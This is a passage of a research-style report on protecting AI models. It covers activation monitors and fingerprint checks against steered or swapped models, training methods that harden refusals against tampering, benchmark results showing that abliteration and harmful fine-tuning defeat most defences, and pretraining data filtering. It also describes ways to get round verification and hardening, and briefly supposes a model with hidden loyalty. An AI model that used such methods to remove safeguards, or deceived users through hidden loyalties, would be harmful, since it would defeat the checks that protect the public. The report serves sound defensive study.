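### Monitors outside the model

A separate program can monitor the activations without relying on the model's reports about them. The simplest kind measures the activations along one direction and raises an alarm if they leave their normal range. *SteeringFrames* (2026) tested this on a model that reads images, using trained frames around the pictures to steer it. When the monitor used the direction that a frame was designed to push along, it caught 91% to 100% of cases with a 5% false positive rate. With a random direction, it typically caught only 6% to 49%, depending on the frame.

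The study also found that the refusal direction normally separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but did little better than chance under a frame that encouraged compliance. This was because harmful requests then looked harmless along that direction. A probe that relies on this direction to recognise harmful conversations could therefore miss them just when the model stops refusing.

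A more general method compares the activations with those of a trusted run, so it doesn't need to know the vector's direction. The machine serving the user records a small summary of its activations, called a fingerprint, along with the reply. A verifier then passes the prompt and reply through a reference model and compares fingerprints. In a method from Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, both sides use the same random matrix, *P*, to compress the activations:

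distance = |*Pa* − *Pâ*|

Here *a* is the activation vector from the serving machine and *â* is the one from the trusted run. A large distance between them suggests that the two runs did different computations.

The distance is rarely exactly zero, because GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs. The verifier therefore has to measure normal variation on machines that haven't been tampered with before setting a threshold.

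Fingerprints can be very small. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores only the largest activation values, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. By comparison, storing full vectors from the last layer of Llama 3.1 70B for 100,000 long queries would take 6.7 terabytes. In its tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprints could reveal 4-bit compression almost perfectly from just two tokens. The reference model must therefore use the same precision as the deployed one, or a harmless difference in precision will cause a false alarm.

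Neither group reported testing steering vectors. A vector strong enough to overturn a refusal would probably change the activations more than compression does, so the methods should detect it, but this needs testing. An operator who steers a model would also have to apply the approved vector in the trusted run.

A dishonest provider could also write a reply with an altered model and take the fingerprint from the official one. The fingerprint would still pass, because it shows that the official model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

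Karvonen and colleagues' other method checks whether each token is the one the reference model would have picked, which a verifier can work out if it has the random seed used for that choice. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match. Suppose the user asks for the bleach-and-ammonia advertisement. With the randomness from the seed included, the reference model gives "I", the start of a refusal, a score of 14 and "Introducing" a score of 6. If the reply begins with "Introducing", the difference of 8 is strong evidence that something other than the reference model produced it.

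Later tokens may be less informative, because a reference model given the start of an advertisement may also predict the rest. Averaging over a long reply could therefore hide the mismatch at the beginning. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large differences helped detect some other faults that an average missed.

The verifier needs a trusted copy of the weights, GPUs large enough to run it, and the full text of the conversation, including any hidden instructions from the operator. It also needs either the fingerprints or the random seed. Checking a reply takes less computation than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking is three to five times faster, so checking every reply would add roughly 20% to 33% to the computation needed to generate them, and checking a random 1% would add about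 0.3% at most. But if an attacker steered only 50 replies, a 1% sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a trusted second run, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would take 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights, and another 18 days to check it.

Anyone who can add a steering vector controls at least some of the software that runs the model. The same access may let them switch off a monitor on that machine, record the activations before adding the vector, or remove the adapter that lets a model report steering. The trusted run should therefore be done on a separate machine by people who cannot change the serving software. Those people should also choose which replies to check only after the replies have been sent, so that nobody can behave honestly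 just for the replies that will be checked.

Customers can do this themselves when an open-weight model runs on someone else's servers. Karvonen and colleagues checked several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B by sending them prompts with random sampling turned off and comparing the replies with those from a trusted copy. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so they would depend on the developer or an outside auditor given access by the developer.

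## Training refusals to survive tampering

Developers cannot detect changes to private copies of an open-weight model, so they have to train it before release to make its refusals harder to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, but independent tests have found that most only slow attackers down.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Safety training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge from its general training in place. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that an attacker who fine-tunes a model is therefore often just removing its refusals. That takes much less training than teaching the model a subject it doesn't know.

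Refusals also tend to depend on very few directions in the activations, which is why abliteration works. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this to the examples that developers use in safety training. Many of these refusals start with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Each example pushes the activations towards whatever makes its own first token more likely. At the last layer, the push is proportional to

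*w*ᵣ − Σ *p*ₖ*w*ₖ

where *w*ᵣ is the vector for the refusal's first token, and the sum is the average of all tokens' vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes towards the same vector, whether the request was about weapons or fraud.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share a change. For the first tokens of the training examples, it is

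stable rank = 1 / (share of examples with the most common first token)

If 80% of refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If ten different first tokens are equally common, it is 10. In experiments on a 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks in the activations, and erasing a single direction was then less effective at stopping refusals. Varying the openings would be a simple remedy, but the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of attack.

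### Training against simulated interference

Several hardening methods simulate an attack during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Latent adversarial training (LAT) simulates changes to the activations. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, write the general objective as

maximise over *θ*: average of [ minimum over *δ* of *z*(*H* + *δ*) ]

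Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *H* for its activations on a harmful request, and *δ* for a change to those activations, up to a maximum size. The score *z* is high when the model is more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. Each training step first searches for the *δ* that lowers the score most, then adjusts the weights to raise the score with that *δ* applied.

The search is slow. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, LAT needed 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the model where ordinary fine-tuning needs one of each. Their own method, ReFAT, skips the search and always simulates the same interference, the loss of the refusal direction. It minimises

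loss = −*p* log P(refusal | *H* − *R*) − (1 − *p*) log P(refusal | *H*) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

averaged over the training examples. *R* is the part of the activations that lies along the refusal direction, and *p* is how often the training removes it. The first term teaches the model to refuse without its usual signal, the second to refuse normally, and the third to stay helpful. Because the refusal direction moves as the weights change, the researchers recalculate it every four training steps.

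They then erased the refusal direction from the finished models. With it erased, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 53.3% of harmful requests, a version hardened with LAT to 45.0%, and the ReFAT version to 10.4%. ReFAT also reduced the rate from 85.6% to 21.1% for Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% for Gemma-7B, with almost no loss of general knowledge. But ReFAT simulates this same attack in training, so the results don't show how well the models would resist a different one.

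Circuit breakers, also known as representation rerouting, change how the model represents harmful requests. For a harmful request, training pushes the cosine similarity between the new activations and the original model's activations towards zero. For a harmless request, it keeps the two close. The later layers then lack the activations that the original model would have used to produce a harmful answer. The objective includes no simulated attack, so it does not train the model to withstand further training.

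TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) does simulate further training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, minimise

*λ*₁ × average of *L*(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ × *L*(retain)

TAR copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would. The loss *L*(attack(*θ*)) measures how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals. TAR then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will prefer harmful answers less strongly. The second loss keeps the model's answers and activations on harmless text close to what they were, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the two losses.

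TAR computes which weight changes would make the attacked copy safer and applies them to the original model. This is an approximation, because an exact adjustment would have to account for how each original weight affected every step of the simulated attack, which would take too much computation.

Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several hardened models in five ways and then tried to jailbreak them. On average, the jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, 72.5% against the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 84.8% against the version with circuit breakers. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

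TAR did better at keeping a model from relearning dangerous knowledge. Across up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the hardened model answered an average of 35.2% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the ordinary model and 25% for guessing. Hardening also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. During development of this version, one loss function stopped the simulated attacker only for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. With a different loss function, the model eventually resisted the whole simulated attack, but a real attacker can continue for longer.

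### Spreading out the refusal signal or hiding it

If abliteration works because refusals depend on one direction, spreading refusals over several directions should make it less effective. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) does this by training models on longer, more detailed refusals. Abliteration reduced the distance between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 37.8% in the standard Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by only 13.4% in the hardened version. The alterations that removed the most refusals also damaged the model's general abilities more.

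In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) leave the original refusal mechanism alone and mislead the attacker about where it is. An attacker usually finds the refusal direction by subtracting average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. The researchers edit a few little-used parts of the MLP steps so that harmful prompts also produce a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. If this decoy is ten times as strong as the real difference, the attacker measures a direction about 84 degrees from the real one and mostly erases the decoy.

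The edit takes about two minutes on one data-centre GPU and leaves all the other weights unchanged. It reduced the success rate of standard abliteration on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 85% to 1.8%, and kept it below 10% in all six model families tested. Against an automated tool that searches for the most effective change to the weights, it reduced the success rate from 88.7% to 18%. An attacker who expected decoys and repeated the measurement succeeded 65% of the time in the worst case. The best of the trained defences was only slightly better, limiting this attacker to 58%.

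Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker does no fine-tuning and has no copy of the model from before the edit, so their defense can't protect a model that is already public. The decoy could also confuse defenders, because Messenger's scanner finds its direction by the same kind of subtraction and would probably measure the decoy too.

A defence against one kind of tampering may do little against another. Kuo and colleagues found that in models hardened against fine-tuning, simple attacks without fine-tuning raised harmful compliance to between 16% and 96%. They propose adding simulated abliteration to the hardening process, which lowered the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%.

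### TamperBench

Researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attacks used to test it, and the results can be far too favourable. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In tests by outsiders, the best defences withstood several hundred steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warned that durability evaluations can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. In its case studies of TAR and one other defence, changing details such as the random seed or the fine-tuning data overturned the original conclusions.

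TamperBench applies the same attacks to every model. It assumes an attacker who has the weights, can change them or the activations in any way, and wants a model that answers harmful requests well. The last condition matters because careless fine-tuning can ruin a model's abilities while stopping it from refusing. When the researchers looked only for the most harmful answers, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. They therefore count an attack only if the model's MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than 10% of its original value.

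The 21 models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have up to 8 billion weights. Some are base models, some have had further training to follow instructions, and five are hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The nine kinds of tampering are:

- fine-tuning on harmless data, either of all the weights or through a LoRA adapter
- fine-tuning on harmful data, again in both forms
- harmful fine-tuning in another language
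- three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which teach the model to respond to a particular jailbreak
- an attack on the activations that leaves the weights unchanged

An automated search tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and each of the eight kinds of fine-tuning, for a total of 6,720 fine-tuning runs. The attack on the activations took seven to eight times as much computation, so the researchers ran it with a single published configuration.

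A language model then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Refusals scored 0, and other answers scored higher the more specific and convincing they were. For every model, at least one attack produced an average score above 0.74 while staying within the 10% limit. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Taking the highest score from so many runs inflates the result a little, since some runs score high by luck. But those same ordinary models also had a high average across all the malicious kinds of tampering, 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker would not need to find the one method that works. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most harmful, and the attack on the activations was comparatively mild for the larger models in the group.

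Larger models weren't more resistant either. In a smaller trial, harmful fine-tuning through a LoRA adapter brought Qwen3-32B's score to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct's to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. Some of the smallest models scored lower, mainly because their harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

### How the five hardened models compared

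Hossain and colleagues used the hardened weights that each defence's developers had published, so mistakes in recreating the defences can't explain the results. They tested ReFAT, LAT, circuit breakers, TAR and CRL (contrastive representation learning), which extends circuit breakers by grouping the activations for harmful prompts together.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusals after malicious tampering | Worst-case harmfulness | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
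|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 0.88 | about 45% |
| ReFAT, LAT and circuit breakers | about 9–13% | above 0.74 | at least 40% |
| CRL | about 9–13% | 0.87 | about 45% |
| TAR | 38% | 0.76 | 18% |

Only TAR made refusals clearly more durable, but it also made the model much weaker. The hardened model's MMLU-Pro score was low partly because it often ignored the instruction to answer with a letter, but more lenient marking only raised the score from 18% to 24%, still far below the ordinary model's. An attacker who got past TAR would have a much weaker model, but honest users would have the weaker model too. The attacker could also use the ordinary version instead, since it is public.

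TAR's measured benefit also depends on which judge scores the answers. With a second automated judge, TAR averaged 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.70 for CRL and 0.76 for the ordinary model. TAR ranked first with both judges, but the second showed a much larger benefit than the first judge's worst-case drop from 0.88 to 0.76.

CRL was more useful against accidents. After fine-tuning on harmless data, its average harmfulness was 0.26, and the ordinary model's was 0.35.

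The researchers also recreated seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, yet the average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. All these tests concern models that learn to refuse, not models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data.

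### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, give a reason why such different defences fail in similar ways. They surveyed fifteen and sorted them by what each tries to do to an attacker. Twelve try to keep the model from learning to give harmful answers. The other three let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process. One of these three, SEAM, minimises

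cos(∇*L*(harmful), ∇*L*(harmless))

where each ∇*L* is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the loss on that kind of text. If the cosine is close to −1, a step that improves the model's harmful answers makes its harmless ones worse.

All fifteen defences account for only some of what an attacker could do. Some protect the model against changes up to a certain size, and others against a short simulated attack. Some scramble the activations that harmful answers use, and others link harmful behaviour to harmless behaviour, as SEAM does. Nothing maintains these conditions after release, so enough further training can move the weights outside the protected region or weaken the link.

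The researchers tested this on six of the defences, none of which was TAR, ReFAT, LAT or circuit breakers. They applied each defence to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run went through the same data three times, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in most runs harmfulness was already rising during the first pass through the data. At the highest learning rate, the six hardened versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the unhardened one finished at 0.528. (These scores are not comparable with TamperBench's main results, which come from a different judge and different requests.)

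The exception was the VAA defence on Zephyr-7B. VAA trains a model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, focusing on the examples it currently handles worst. Harmfulness rose slightly but never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. The defence again reduced general ability, with the hardened Zephyr starting at 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary version. VAA worked much less well on the other models. At the highest learning rate on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. This was a partial success, though not the kind its designers intended, because an attacker would have little use for such a weakened model.

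A model can also become more harmful and more capable at the same time. In a version of Llama-2 hardened with a defence called Vaccine, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and the ability score from 0.451 to 0.537. Each run used a single random seed and the same harmful dataset, so the exact figures could change in a repeat. The direction is less likely to change, since it was consistent across 72 runs. Zephyr resisted three passes of the attack but might fail under a longer one.

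### Attempts to prove that fine-tuning will be slow

A proof could in principle cover attacks that nobody has tried. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, looked for one in the mathematics of training. Fine-tuning moves the weights in many small steps, each of which should reduce the model's error on the new data. If the error curves sharply, a large step overshoots, so the steps have to be small. Let *L* be the sharpest curvature. For the best method of a standard type, on a simple bowl-shaped error, the number of steps that guarantees coming within *ε* of the lowest error is

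steps ≥ √(2*L* × distance² / *ε*) − 1

where the distance is between the starting weights and the best ones. Making *L* 10,000 times larger therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 100.

The SpecDef method increases the curvature without changing the model's answers. Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and its output is *a* × *b* × *x*. Changing the weights to *a* = 10,000 and *b* = 0.0001 leaves every output the same. But raising *b* by 0.0001, which used to change the output by 0.01%, now doubles it. SpecDef does something similar to a few of the model's layers. Ordinary training steps then wreck the model, and steps small enough to avoid this are too small to have any effect.

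Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to forget hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, the model relearned the material in about 20 to 120 training steps. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to retrain the model ruined it before it relearned the material. To protect refusals, the multiplier had to reach a million before every attempt at harmful fine-tuning failed. General test scores barely changed, and applying SpecDef to a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds.

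The same paper proves that this protection has a limit. An attacker who understands the defence can reduce a multiplier *M* to

*M*^(1/*k*)

by training a model up to *k* times as large. With *k* = 3, a multiplier of a million falls to 100. If the developer raises the multiplier to a trillion, the attacker needs only *k* = 6 to get back to 100. The defence becomes a million times stronger on paper, and the attacker's cost roughly doubles.

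Under standard assumptions, this result applies to any defence that works by slowing training in this way, so a better version of SpecDef would have the same weakness. The researchers also concede that an attacker could reverse SpecDef's own changes directly. Slowing training does not prevent abliteration, which involves no training.

### What a delay is worth

Delaying the loss of refusals helps most against people who aren't trying to remove them. Rosati and colleagues distinguish this "safety" setting, where the danger is accidental damage or casual misuse, from a "security" setting with a determined attacker. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer records will stop when the model does its job, so the defence only has to preserve the refusals until then. A developer may also have a legal reason to harden a model. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that under existing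 US-style tort law, a company might fail in its duty to take reasonable care if it makes its model too easy to turn to harmful uses.

The value of hardening against a determined attacker depends on how long it delays the attack and how many people have to do the work themselves. Suppose removing a model's refusals takes ten minutes on a rented GPU that costs $3 an hour, and hardening makes it take 100 times as long. The time rises to about 17 hours and the cost from 50 cents to $50, which might discourage someone who is merely curious. But if one person does the work and uploads the result, and 10,000 people download it, the extra cost is about half a cent per download.

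Delay is therefore more useful if platforms remove altered copies quickly, because more people then have to alter the model themselves. A delay of months would also be more useful because it would give others time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model could exploit. None of the tests above suggests a delay that long. In most of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose over the same stretch of training in hardened and unhardened models.

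A developer deciding whether to publish a model should therefore assume that someone will remove its refusals. Hardening is still worthwhile if users lose little by it, but a short delay doesn't justify a large loss of ability like TAR's.

### Defences that need control of fine-tuning

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can turn a short delay into lasting protection, because it decides how much training each customer gets. If a model's refusals reliably survive 300 steps of fine-tuning, the company can stop every job at 200. It would have to count steps across repeated jobs on the same model, and honest customers who needed more training would not be able to get it.

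TamperBench includes a weaker attack that resembles this situation, which trains the model briefly on almost entirely harmless data. Hossain and colleagues adjusted two defences to resist it. One, Booster, penalises a model during safety training if a single simulated step of harmful training would make it much better at giving harmful answers. Booster reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The other, a version of TAR, reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 for every combination of defence and model.

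The company can also intervene while the customer's job runs. It can mix examples of good refusals into the customer's data, or add a penalty to the training loss when the model drifts away from safe behaviour. Mixing in refusals is the method that worked on Mistral-7B in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, but it also caused many unnecessary refusals. The first stage of a defence called Antibody hardens the model before release. The second changes how much each of the customer's examples counts during fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues left the second stage out of their survey because someone training a downloaded model could skip it.

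Other defences repair the model after fine-tuning, either with more safety training or by editing the weights that seem responsible for the damage. They work only if the company holds the finished model and decides whether the customer may use it.

*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows a basic limit to what a provider can catch by judging a customer's training examples or later requests one at a time. The provider therefore still needs to audit the finished model. If the provider later publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, it no longer controls fine-tuning, and the only remaining safeguard is the hardening in the weights.

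## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Hardening is meant to protect a model's refusals but leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. Another approach is to stop the model from learning the dangerous material, so it has less to reveal if someone removes the refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons.

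### How the filter works

The filter screens the text used for pretraining, the general training that comes before fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues started with WMDP-Bio, a collection of 24,453 biology papers with a matching test. WMDP-Bio covers knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself considered hazardous.

A language model read 15,231 of these papers, listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and checked that each was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were common in general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "bioinformatics".

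A program then searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two. About 92% of the 410 million web documents passed at this stage. A classifier estimates the probability that each part of the remaining documents contains the unwanted knowledge. The filter removes a document if any part scores above 1.05%. This low threshold removes many harmless documents so that the filter misses few dangerous ones.

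The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter removes every document with at least two listed terms, without using the classifier. The weak filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training but uses the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contain more science. Even using the classifier throughout would add less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

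### What the filtered models knew

Each model has 6.9 billion weights. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with the WMDP-Bio test, which has four possible answers per question. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% on both.

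| Model | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When each answer was rated separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general scores hardly changed. But the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment also could not test whether a more capable model might infer some of the missing material from related science.

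### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP-Bio papers. They report that the filtered models resisted this attack for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest comparable attack they found in earlier research had 3,000 steps, and most had far fewer.

They ran the same attack on unfiltered models hardened with circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training. Before any tampering, these models withheld dangerous knowledge about as well as the filtered ones. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on dangerous knowledge. The researchers did not test TAR, which they considered expensive and delicate.

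When a prompt included 16 sample questions with answers, models with circuit breakers revealed less than models trained on filtered data. Under an attack on the activations, circuit breakers with latent adversarial training did better than filtering on the multiple-choice test but worse when the model rated answers separately. Models with both kinds of defence had the best results overall.

The attack did have an effect, so "resisted" should be read with care. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment as showing that an attacker needs up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance.

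### Missing and suppressed knowledge

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access only to what the model already knows. If a model had never learned that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas, it could only guess, and the attacker would have to supply that fact and any others it lacked.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after a model has acquired it. A common method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), fine-tunes the model to minimise

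loss = |*h*(dangerous text) − *cu*|² + *α*|*h*(other text) − *h*₀(other text)|²

Here *h* stands for the activations of the model being changed and *h*₀ for those of the original. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a random direction, *u*, with strength *c*. The second term keeps the activations for other text as they were. *α* sets the balance between the two terms. The model then does badly on dangerous subjects, but much of what it learned about them may remain in the weights, and a little fine-tuning can make that knowledge usable again.

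Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared RMU with filtering in models of up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. In the largest models, undoing RMU took two-thirds as much text as undoing a filter that removed whole documents, and one-thirteenth as much as undoing their most thorough filter. How much filtering improves on unlearning therefore depends heavily on the filter.

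Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had filtered out. Leaving out some details of the training method, that step is

*θ* ← *θ* + *cη*∇*L*(removed documents)

where *θ* stands for the weights, *η* for the normal step size, *c* for the strength of the suppression and *L* for the prediction error. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error, and this step moves them the opposite way.

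A filtered model with about 1 billion weights needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised the number of tokens needed to 0.15 million, and suppression during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million. The last figure is about 20 times the figure for filtering alone, but only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but they are based on how well a model predicts medical articles, not on test scores. Fine-tuning on such articles teaches a model their style as well as their content, so it may predict them accurately before it has relearned the facts needed to pass a test. The models were also much smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

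Besides filtering the training data, O'Brien and colleagues tried adding versions of the WMDP-Bio papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten with incorrect information. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and in several tests it raised the models' scores for dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

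### The price of putting the knowledge back

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack of ten thousand steps costs about $50. The four attacks on each model took 17 hours on two GPUs, or about 8.5 GPU-hours per attack, while training one of the models took about 15,600 GPU-hours. An attacker with the right data can therefore try to restore the knowledge with less than a thousandth of the computation used to train the model.

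O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computation is cheap, but reply that good training data may be the real obstacle, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. This is only partly convincing, because the sum includes the cost of writing the test questions, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. But collecting truly hazardous material could be much harder, because an attacker would need the expertise to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

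Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the missing data is easy to get. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. These models learn from amino acid sequences as language models learn from text. Filtering made them worse at predicting viral proteins and barely changed their predictions of other proteins, and the effect was larger in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins, which are mostly in public databases, restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

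The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. But the evidence on how the delay changes with size is mixed. Larger protein models needed more retraining relative to their original training, while larger language models in the two medical studies needed less. None of these 2026 studies trained a language model as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*, which are far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

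### Reading what the model never learned

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of WMDP-Bio papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

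They reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model. This is reasonable when the answer is a single fact in an abstract. It is weaker when a beginner needs help to understand a technical paper, combine several sources or correct a failed experiment, and models have become much better at such work since 2025. A developer should therefore test a filtered model with search turned on. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a similar test of gpt-oss before its release, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web during training.

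O'Brien and colleagues think this weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could leave sensitive biology out of the model's training data and give trusted researchers a database that the model can read. Other users would get the same model without the database.

### Useful science lost to the filter

The list of blocked terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "microcephaly", which are common in ordinary medical writing. The strong filter removed 8.4% of the web documents, while a version that used the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 0.94%. If that classifier was roughly right, about nine in ten of the documents the strong filter removed were harmless. General tests may not reveal the damage, because few of their questions concern specialised biology. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the loss could affect models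 in ways that standard tests miss, but they regard better classification as a solvable engineering problem.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. If an article about growing vegetables mentions foodborne illness in one sentence, their method replaces the medical words with a placeholder and lets the model learn from the rest. For the same reduction in medical ability, this did less harm to the models' knowledge of biology than removing whole documents. It could also remove more medical ability. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as a token-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights using about 1/7,000 of the training computation, compared with about 1/30 to match a document-filtered model of the same size.

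Someone also has to decide which knowledge to remove. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, warns that the same methods can suppress knowledge of historical events or political views. Filtering a public dataset could also affect models that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing.

### Harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge

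Filtering seems much less effective against dispositions, such as a willingness to produce abuse or comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues compared two 1.7-billion-weight models trained by another team, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to jailbreak by fine-tuning and was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

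They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not for behaviour that a model can produce without such facts. Their experiments did not cover deception or hidden loyalty, but the same reasoning applies. A model that secretly favours one company's products needs only the ability to write persuasively, which it also uses for honest work. Phishing and many other kinds of fraud also require little specialist knowledge, so an abliterated model could help with them even if its developer had filtered all dangerous biology out of the training data. A pretraining filter also cannot stop someone from adding a backdoor during fine-tuning.

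Filtered models still need to refuse some questions, partly because they may answer confidently and wrongly. One of Rathi and Radford's models listed cancer among the possible causes of dry lips. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. This is evidence against some researchers' worry that a model couldn't learn to refuse questions on a subject it knew nothing about. The document-filtered model, however, had trouble distinguishing medical questions from ordinary ones.

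### Use by developers

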